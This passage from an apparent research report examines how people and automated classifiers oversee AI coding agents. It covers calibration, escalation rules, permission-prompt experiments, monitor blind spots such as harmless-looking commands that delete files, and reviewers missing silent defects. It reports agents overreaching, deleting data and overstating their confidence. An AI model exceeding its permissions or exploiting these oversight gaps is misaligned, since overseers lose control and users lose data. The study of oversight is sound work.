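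Ordinary training can't minimise this loss directly because it jumps between 0 and 1, leaving no slope to follow. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced it with a smooth loss that leads to the same best rule. They treat "defer" as an extra answer alongside the ordinary ones, so the loss for one training example is

−log P(y) − 1(m = y) · log P(defer),

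where P is the probability the system gives to each possible answer. The first term rewards the system for favouring the correct answer. The second rewards it for favouring "defer", but only on examples that the person got right.

The standard loss does not account for the person's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a more general version in which the loss for deferring is α · 1(m ≠ y) + β. The constant β plays the same role as c in the escalation rule. With α = 1, the system should defer only if the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than β.

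Even this version treats every mistake by the model as equally bad. For an agent, leaking a password is far worse than wrongly blocking a test, so the escalation rule weights the two mistakes separately, as L and B.

Learning to defer also needs much more information about the person, because the training data must include the person's own answers to cases whose correct answers are known. This data is hard to collect for harmful agent actions. If 0.1% of actions are harmful, a person would have to review about 50,000 real actions to see 50 harmful ones. Developers can plant harmful actions instead, but people may handle planted cases differently from real ones.

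Mou and colleagues point out that a running system can measure a person's accuracy only on the cases it defers to them. If it underestimates their accuracy on a certain kind of case, it may stop sending them those cases and never collect the data that would correct the estimate. Standard methods also assume that a person's accuracy stays constant. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) reject this assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* because people tire.

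### Why confidence scores need calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, the model should be right in about 80% of the cases scored at 80%.

If a team can review 20% of cases and sends a person the 20% with the lowest confidence scores, only the order of the scores matters. But the escalation rule needs an accurate probability because it multiplies the probability of harm by a loss. If a screen gives a 0.01% chance of harm when the true chance is 0.1%, the rule will allow an action that the stronger reviewer should have seen. Learning to defer compares the model's probability of being right with the person's, so a distorted estimate of either can send a case to the wrong one. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) develops a version of the method to address this problem.

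Agents can greatly overestimate how likely their work is to be correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked the same models how likely the finished code was to be correct. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average of 73%, but only 35% of its solutions worked. The figures were 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the size of the gap may have changed. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence, and suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it.

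Developers can correct inflated confidence scores by fitting them to past results. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard correction reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to 1. But this kind of correction doesn't change the order of the scores, and a randomly chosen successful task scored higher than a randomly chosen failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that gave every task a 35% chance of success would be well calibrated on this test, but its scores wouldn't help anyone choose which tasks to review.

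Calibration is especially hard to check when harm is rare. To confirm that actions scored at 1 in 9,000 are harmful that often, a developer would need tens of thousands of correctly labelled actions with scores near that level, which few developers are likely to have. In practice, p will often be a rough estimate for a whole class of actions, so the example's precise thresholds are more useful for showing how the costs trade off than for choosing thresholds in a real system.

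### Equal accuracy, unequal review

Two equally accurate agents can need very different amounts of review, because one better indicates which of its answers are wrong. In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues measured this at the AI company Scale AI with 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent reads a patient's record and decides whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also states its confidence in each answer, and a human reviews the answers whose confidence is below a threshold.

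The reliability of the combined system is

coverage × accuracy on accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of human review.

Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. A system qualified only if a cautious lower estimate of its reliability reached the target. The clearest comparison was between two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

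| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy on the half of cases it was most confident about | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Human review needed for a 76% reliability target | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Human review needed for an 80% reliability target | 59.2% | 41.6% |

To reach the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review than Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's wrong answers were more concentrated among its lower-confidence answers, so a person could correct more of them in fewer reviews.

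The exact percentages depend partly on which thresholds were possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the 76% target in development sent every case to a person. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better than the equally accurate MiniMax-M3, but it required 61.9% of cases to be reviewed, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest workable threshold overshot the target. Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4 is more convincing because it also appears at the 80% target.

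A larger limitation is that no clinician reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human reviewers would get 90% of them right. When they assumed 80% instead, the share of cases needing review to reach the 76% target rose to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5.

Here a weaker reviewer receives more cases, but under the escalation rule they receive fewer. The escalation rule compares the harm prevented with the cost of review and stops when the cost is greater. A fixed reliability target has to be met however much review that takes, and each review by a weaker person contributes less towards it, so more reviews are needed. In the main test, no amount of review could raise reliability above the assumed 90%. An organisation that sets a target without measuring how well its reviewers perform could respond to poor review by sending them more cases.

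### What each way of choosing misses

Confidence is one of several signals that can be used to choose which cases a person reviews. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports a study in which targeted escalation caught more misbehaviour than reviewing everything.

**Risk score.** The automated reviewer can estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, or how much harm to expect, and escalate the actions with the highest scores. This is the closest match to the escalation rule, but it misses harmful actions that the reviewer rates as safe, such as a deletion it misclassifies as authorised by the user. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) describes the same weakness in a system where one model screens work for another, because errors that the first model clears never reach the second. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, and something in the system had flagged a deviation in only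 31% of them. Escalating on those flags would have left a person unaware of most of the failures.

Escalating the cases that a model is least sure about can save a lot of work. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) compared ways to choose which patients' treatment histories a person should check after a language model had divided them into successive lines of therapy. Reducing the remaining error to 5% required reviewing 81.9% of patients when they were chosen at random, 62.2% when chosen by the model's confidence, and 44.6% when chosen by the paper's own method. An ideal selector that knew where the errors were needed 29.8%, so choosing by confidence achieved well under half of the possible saving over random selection.

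Choosing cases by the model's uncertainty misses confident mistakes, which were common in the programming tests. Kaddour and colleagues found that, across all models and methods, 62% of the estimated chances of success for failed tasks were 70% or higher. This approach also doesn't account for the stakes, since a model may be unsure about a harmless formatting change and quite sure about deleting a database.

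A rule can select cases by type of action, for example by sending every payment, deletion or change to a production system to a person. It doesn't require an estimate of how likely an action is to be harmful, and an agent can't avoid review through persuasion. But the rule misses harmful actions of types that nobody listed, as well as series of permitted actions that together get around a control. It also sends many harmless actions to review, which uses up reviewers' attention.

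Simple categories can still work well for choosing which cases to review. Chatrath and colleagues tested a rule that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a person, along with any other verdict below a confidence threshold. They expected the rule to send cases to review unnecessarily, but on average it sent 48.9% of cases, compared with 53.0% for a confidence threshold alone. Indeterminate verdicts were right only 49.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for definite ones, so the category was a useful sign of error. However, the rule would keep sending indeterminate verdicts to a person even if a later model became good at them.

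A developer can run several automated reviewers and escalate a case when they disagree. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) uses agreement between predictors as a confidence signal, partly because models tend to overstate their confidence. This method can miss errors that all the reviewers share. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict success before a task began, the models agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Escalating only the disagreements would have left wrong predictions unchecked on about three quarters of all tasks.

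When the models were asked to look for bugs in finished code, agreement fell to 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. Sending only the disagreements to a person would reduce the share of tasks with an unchecked wrong prediction to about 27%, but the person would have to review more than half of the tasks. Disagreement can also mean that reviewers differ over what counts as risky, which another opinion may not settle.

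**Random sample.** The other methods choose cases using assumptions about where the problems are, and a random sample can reveal problems those assumptions miss. Jarmak recommends reviewing some unflagged cases to estimate how much the automated reviewer misses. However, random selection is a poor way to catch rare harm. In the earlier example, a random sample of 500 of the actions that auto mode allowed would have only about a one in ten chance of including either of the 2 harmful ones.

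A strong conclusion requires a large sample. If a perfect reviewer found nothing harmful among 500 random actions, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 30 times the rate in the example. Jarmak suggests sampling more heavily from groups in which the automated reviewer is likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the normal mix of cases. Many of these reviews would not be made under the escalation rule, because each one is unlikely to prevent a loss. They are useful for estimating p, which the rule takes as given, for the actions that the automated reviewer allows.

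## What people catch when they approve actions one at a time

The escalation rule needs a value for q, the share of harmful actions that a person stops. The 13.6% in the earlier examples comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, in its announcement making auto mode the default in Claude Code. The results also show how much a person adds after an automated reviewer has checked the same action.

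### The planted-command experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They answered approval prompts while working in a coding environment made for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic compared these decisions with auto mode's on the same commands.

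The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89.0%). The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are about 12% to 16% for the testers and 87% to 91% for auto mode, so the difference is too large to be due to chance. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed about the same throughout.

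Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly, and they might have missed an early command too. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing at random or how many testers were in each group. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses.

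### What a person adds to the automated reviewer

Anthropic also reported that auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. The other counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

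Suppose a developer uses both reviewers and runs a command only if both allow it. The share of harmful commands that at least one of them stops is

d_A + (1 − d_A) × d_H|miss,

where d_A is the share that the automated reviewer stops and d_H|miss is the share of its misses that the person stops. The testers stopped 6 of auto mode's 116 misses, or 5.2%, so joint detection is

0.890 + 0.110 × 0.052 = 0.896.

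Adding a person therefore raises detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. Six cases are few, so the 95% confidence interval for the 5.2% is wide, from about 2% to 11%. Even at the top of that range, joint detection would be only about 90.2%.

The formula should use the testers' catch rate on the commands auto mode missed, which was 5.2%, rather than their overall rate of 13.6%. The overall rate would be correct only if the testers' mistakes were unrelated to auto mode's, in which case they would have caught about 16 of the 116 misses. They caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode also stopped, and if the sessions were independent, a gap this large between the two rates would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Some commands were probably less obviously dangerous, so both the testers and auto mode were more likely to miss them. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor planted.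 If there were only a few, most of auto mode's misses could come from one or two of them, and the 5.2% would be weak evidence about other commands.

The same distinction applies to the escalation rule, so when an automated reviewer has already allowed an action, q should be the share of the reviewer's misses that the person catches. With that q, reading the roughly 9,950 actions that auto mode allowed in the earlier example would still cost 9,950 but would prevent only about 1,000 in losses, instead of 2,700. With those costs, escalation would be the best choice only when the probability of harm was between 0.193% and 0.200%, which is too narrow a range to use.

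The formula also applies only if either reviewer can stop a command. In some systems, the automated reviewer flags a command and the person decides. If the testers' decisions stayed the same, such a system would stop only the 137 commands that both reviewers caught, or 13.0%. This figure is probably too low, because the testers saw no warning and a flag might have made them look harder.

An independent experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a similar arrangement, also without warnings. People who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

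In one group of 44 people, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and left the other 10, including all 7 overreaching ones, for each participant to decide. The participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions. In another group, 34 people decided on all 18 actions themselves and approved 40% of the overreaching ones. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that fewer, better-chosen prompts made people more likely to refuse overreaching actions.

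Yan also tried letting people set rules in advance. A third group, of 35 people, chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which sent most decisions back to approval prompts. This group let through more overreach than either of the other groups, and of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, 133 ran because a participant approved them at a prompt.

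### Limits of the experiment

Anthropic's testers had little to protect, because they weren't working on their own projects. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. A tester who assumed the study environment was disposable might reasonably have approved a deletion they would refuse on their own machine.

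Other features of the study should have made the task easier, since the testers knew they were being evaluated and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. On balance, the experiment probably still understates what developers would catch in their own code, but it doesn't show by how much.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product and published the results to explain why it was changing the default. The announcement doesn't list the planted commands or describe the testers' experience. The text calls them professional testers, but the caption on the chart Willison describes calls them developers. The difference matters because professional testers may not be used to reading shell commands.

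The comparison lacks a false-alarm rate. A reviewer that refused every command would have caught all 1,053, so detection alone can't show which reviewer is better. Auto mode's false-alarm rate was 0.4% in March. The nearest figure for people is the roughly 3% of prompts that Claude Code users refuse. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were only about 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. For auto mode, the ratio would be about 220. These ratios combine figures from different groups and periods, but they suggest that auto mode catches more dangerous commands without refusing a larger share of harmless ones.

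In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and completed 94.1% of the necessary actions, so they wrongly refused about 6%.

That detection rate is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but the task was quite different. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of shell commands. They saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which involved overreach, and they had just answered questions about what they would let an assistant do. The overreach was also milder. Most people in this group (88%) let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few users would mind. Excluding that action, they blocked 68% of the overreach. The share of harmful actions that people catch therefore varies, and developers can't safely assume that 13.6% applies to another product.

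Another limitation is that the planted commands were visibly dangerous. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied commands that look harmless but run harmful code. One example is `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary build files and then rebuilds the program. A project file called the Makefile determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes only the build folder, and in another it removes the source code and its version history. The command is identical in both projects, so neither a person nor a classifier can tell the harmless case from the harmful one by reading it.

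Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the tool the user asked the agent to run secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. They tested six existing systems, including auto mode, and between 35.3% and 94.1% of the tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. They ran auto mode with models from other companies, so the results don't measure Anthropic's product. But they do show that the 89% detection rate shouldn't be applied to harm that the command's text doesn't reveal.

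The paper's own system first runs the command in a sandbox, then gives a model a short report of what the command did. If the model rejects the command, the system restores the earlier state. In tests, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the system wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. A person could review the same report instead of a model, and it would be more informative than the command alone.

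Public complaints suggest that uninformative prompts are a problem. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Of those 105, 80 involved automatic approval, 31 involved prompts that didn't tell the user enough, and some involved both. In one example of an uninformative prompt, the user had asked Codex to replace a single word in a file, and Codex asked for approval to run a shell script. The reports can't show how often this happens, because people rarely report a prompt that worked.

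### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 represented damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

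Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but users chose their own mode. People who chose auto mode may have had more experience, better sandboxes or less dangerous work. Or they may have given the agent longer and riskier tasks, which would make the comparison understate auto mode's advantage. Anthropic reports no adjustment for such differences.

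The model's grading may also favour auto mode. The auto mode classifier tends to mistake vague requests for permission, and the grading model similarly had to judge whether the user had asked for the harmful action. If it made the same mistake, it would have excused some of the harmful actions that auto mode wrongly allowed. Anthropic doesn't report checking the grades against human judgements.

The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates of harm in ordinary use. Comparing the two modes could also mislead if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one of them. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

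Some commands in the manual sessions may never have reached a person, because a user's standing rule had approved them in advance. The comparison is therefore between two settings as people use them, which is useful for choosing a default but doesn't isolate the quality of human review.

Auto mode's advantage was much smaller here than in the experiment, where testers let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. Manually approved sessions contained serious harm only 2.6 times as often as auto mode sessions. Developers may catch more on their own projects than the testers did. The classifier may also do worse on real mistakes than on planted commands, since it missed 17% of real overeager actions in March. Manual approval let through more harm in both comparisons, but the size of the difference remains uncertain.

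### What approval rates reveal

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and by August the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and notes that users reject an agent's plans much more often.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most of what an agent asks to do is harmless. With b for the base rate, and q and f for the shares of harmful and harmless actions that the person refuses, the approval rate is

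1 − [b × q + (1 − b) × f].

Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful and the reviewer refuses 3% of harmless actions, perhaps because they would rather do something another way. Their approval rate would be 96.9% if they refused every harmful action and 97.0% if they approved them all, so it is hard to tell from the rate whether they catch harmful actions.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that a reviewer has stopped paying attention. Auto-review in Codex approved 99.0% of the requests in the snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues published, a higher rate than that of Claude Code users, even though an automated reviewer doesn't get bored. The planted commands are much better evidence about attention, because Anthropic knew that they should be refused.

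### How people say they handle prompts

When Salerno and colleagues asked developers how they handled permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. Some chose more than one answer. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Most respondents said they paid more attention to riskier requests. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Yet Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands that appeared in the middle of a coding task, even though such commands ought to attract this kind of scrutiny. The testers may have been less careful than the survey respondents, or they may not have read enough of each command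 to notice that it needed a closer look. A third of the respondents admitted that they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share is higher.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share for a single kind was highest for access to the internet and outside tools (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

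Reviewing code carefully had little connection to approving actions carefully. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review.

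Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Their results give little support to the idea that warning developers about incidents is enough to make them read prompts, though the researchers don't claim that awareness makes people careless. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven kinds of action.

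Both surveys rely on self-reports from volunteers who don't represent all developers. Neither can show how many dangerous requests the respondents actually approved.

### Avoiding the prompts altogether

A person can stop a command at an approval prompt only if the prompt appears, and many Claude Code users had chosen to skip prompts for some or all commands. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had a rule approving shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Rules that allowed every command beginning with `python` or `node` were much more common than rules that allowed any shell command. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

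These choices lower the share of harmful actions that people stop. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. If dangerous commands were equally common in every session, a person who caught 13.6% of those that reached a prompt would stop about 10% of all dangerous commands. Broad rules would lower that share further.

Trębacz and colleagues describe similar behaviour among Codex users. Some responded to frequent requests by switching to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's restrictions. Others approved commands they didn't understand because they were tired, lacked expertise or both. In such cases, adding prompts could reduce human review.

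Removing prompts can be reasonable when the agent runs in a sandbox that excludes anything valuable. Three of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they paid less attention inside a controlled environment, where they relied on the sandbox to limit the damage. Removing the same prompts is much riskier on a developer's ordinary machine, where it may let the agent reach passwords and shared servers.

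### From approving steps to interrupting runs

Experienced Claude Code users turn on full automatic approval more often than new users do. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. These sessions took place before Anthropic released auto mode, so no classifier was checking the commands in the user's place.

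More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in users' strategy.

The rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users supervise more closely overall. Users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it instead. This would likely increase interruptions even if they paid the same attention or less. The comparison is also between people at different stages, and users who disliked working with agents may have left before reaching 750 sessions.

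People mostly interrupt agents to improve the work. Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reasons were that the agent lacked technical context or needed correcting (32%) and that it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing a dangerous action wasn't among the common reasons Anthropic listed.

The developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues gave similar answers. Their most common reason for intervening, selected by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. About half intervened when the agent changed more than they had asked, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting to correct the work can still prevent harm, since an agent that has misunderstood its task may go on to delete the wrong thing, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how often interruptions prevent harm.

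To interrupt an agent, the person also has to notice the problem in time. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Few people will watch closely for that long, and a destructive command can finish before someone who is watching presses stop.

Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic may not see every check customers make, so the true figures could be higher. In a separate account of its security work, Anthropic says it expects supervising agents by interrupting them to work much less well when one person is running several.

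Developers who give agents more autonomy don't appear to compensate with other protections. Wu, Wermke and colleagues tested whether the autonomy people granted in 11 kinds of work was related to their use of safeguards such as restricted access or extra human review. None of the 110 comparisons showed a statistically significant relationship. Users of more autonomous agents also tended to approve requests without close review more often.

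## What people catch when they review finished work

A developer who lets an agent run without approving each step still has to decide whether to accept the result. They can see the whole change, the original request and any test results, and can usually wait until they have time to read them. But there is much more to read than at an approval prompt, and they didn't follow how the agent produced the work. The work may also contain a silent defect, an error that passes the tests and other visible checks, so nothing prompts the developer to look for it.

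### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people find such errors. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each complete six short programming tasks using a coding agent. Participants' code had to pass a set of checks before they handed it in, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two, and in the other two contained an error that made the checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it.

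In one task, the agent had to add up each member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). Nine of the 12 people who faced the refund error fixed it, but only 1 of 12 fixed an error that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking. Because the rate varied so much between defects, a different set could have produced a very different average. The overall rate is well above the 13.6% in Anthropic's approval experiment, but the tasks differ too much to conclude that people are generally better at reviewing finished work.

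Participants rarely realised they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for the defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they didn't, so asking reviewers how sure they are would reveal little. Asking how thoroughly they had checked was somewhat more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough for the one they fixed. But people used the scale differently, so a rating was informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings.

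Successful reviews took 10.8 minutes on average and unsuccessful ones 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so the gap doesn't show that the failed reviews would have succeeded with five more minutes. People who succeeded also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye tracking and heart-rate measurements didn't reliably distinguish successful reviews from failed ones.

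### Where the checking failed

Almost everyone did some checking of their own. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Silent-defect task with a recorded outcome | 71 |
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
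| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. They most often missed defects because they used untargeted checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five attempts, participants produced output that exposed the defect but misread that output.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. Their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, while their confidence hardly changed. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but recognised the defect in 54% of second-round attempts, up from 31%. The feedback may have taught them what to look for, although practice could also explain the improvement.

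A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. These counts add up to 13 fixes out of 35, but their overall figure for silent defects that followed a visible failure is 40%, which would be 14. If the missing fix belongs to the second group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

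The share of silent defects that people fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People who regularly delegate work to agents may learn to get better results from them without becoming better at spotting their mistakes.

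### Understanding code that an agent wrote

An agent can write code that its user couldn't have written, so the user has to judge work beyond their own ability. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested how well people understand code produced this way. They asked 54 computer science students to build a browser-based variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students didn't know they would have to answer questions about their code afterwards.

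The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on the questions. All the students then had to add features without the agent. The agent group did only slightly better, even though it started from more complete code. Balepur and colleagues' analysis suggests that weaker understanding cancelled out much of that advantage.

These results are only indirect evidence about review, because nobody asked the students to find errors. Half the questions tested whether they remembered what was in their code, which matters less to a reviewer who has the file open. The agent group scored lower on three of the four kinds of question. The exception was predicting how the website would behave if a piece of code changed, which is probably the skill closest to finding a defect.

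Students who reviewed the agent's edits more actively understood the code better. The seven who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through automatically by typing their next request. The first group had done better on a test of web programming before the task, so careful review may not have caused the difference. Even the first group scored below the average for students who used the chatbot.

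Professional developers describe a similar distance from the code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. One struggled even to change a font size because, in effect, someone else had written the code. Others said that whenever the agent fixed a problem, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

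The developers tried to prevent mistakes before the agent started by limiting what it could do and agreeing on a plan with it. They rarely watched it work. Many divided large tasks into small ones, which made each result easier to review, but splitting work this finely is less practical for agents that run overnight. The interviews took place in July and August 2025.

To save time on the final review, developers relied on four shortcuts:

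- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations to the workload, not laziness. But relying on passing tests lets silent defects through. One developer argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then leave the code unread. This works only if the tests include the case that fails, such as a charge with an equal refund, and thinking of that case is the hardest part of the review.

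Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is even riskier, because reviewers are least likely to notice mistakes there. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and said the lines "looked legit".

### More code than people can read

The participants in these experiments reviewed one piece of work at a time. Work arrives faster in a company that uses agents heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

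The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
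| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests grew so much, people still commented on about 1.7 times as many as before, but the number that received no human review grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but reviewers had less time for each one.

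Reviewers didn't seem to neglect AI-written code in particular. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The decline in human review therefore seems to come more from a shortage of reviewers' time than from special trust in AI code.

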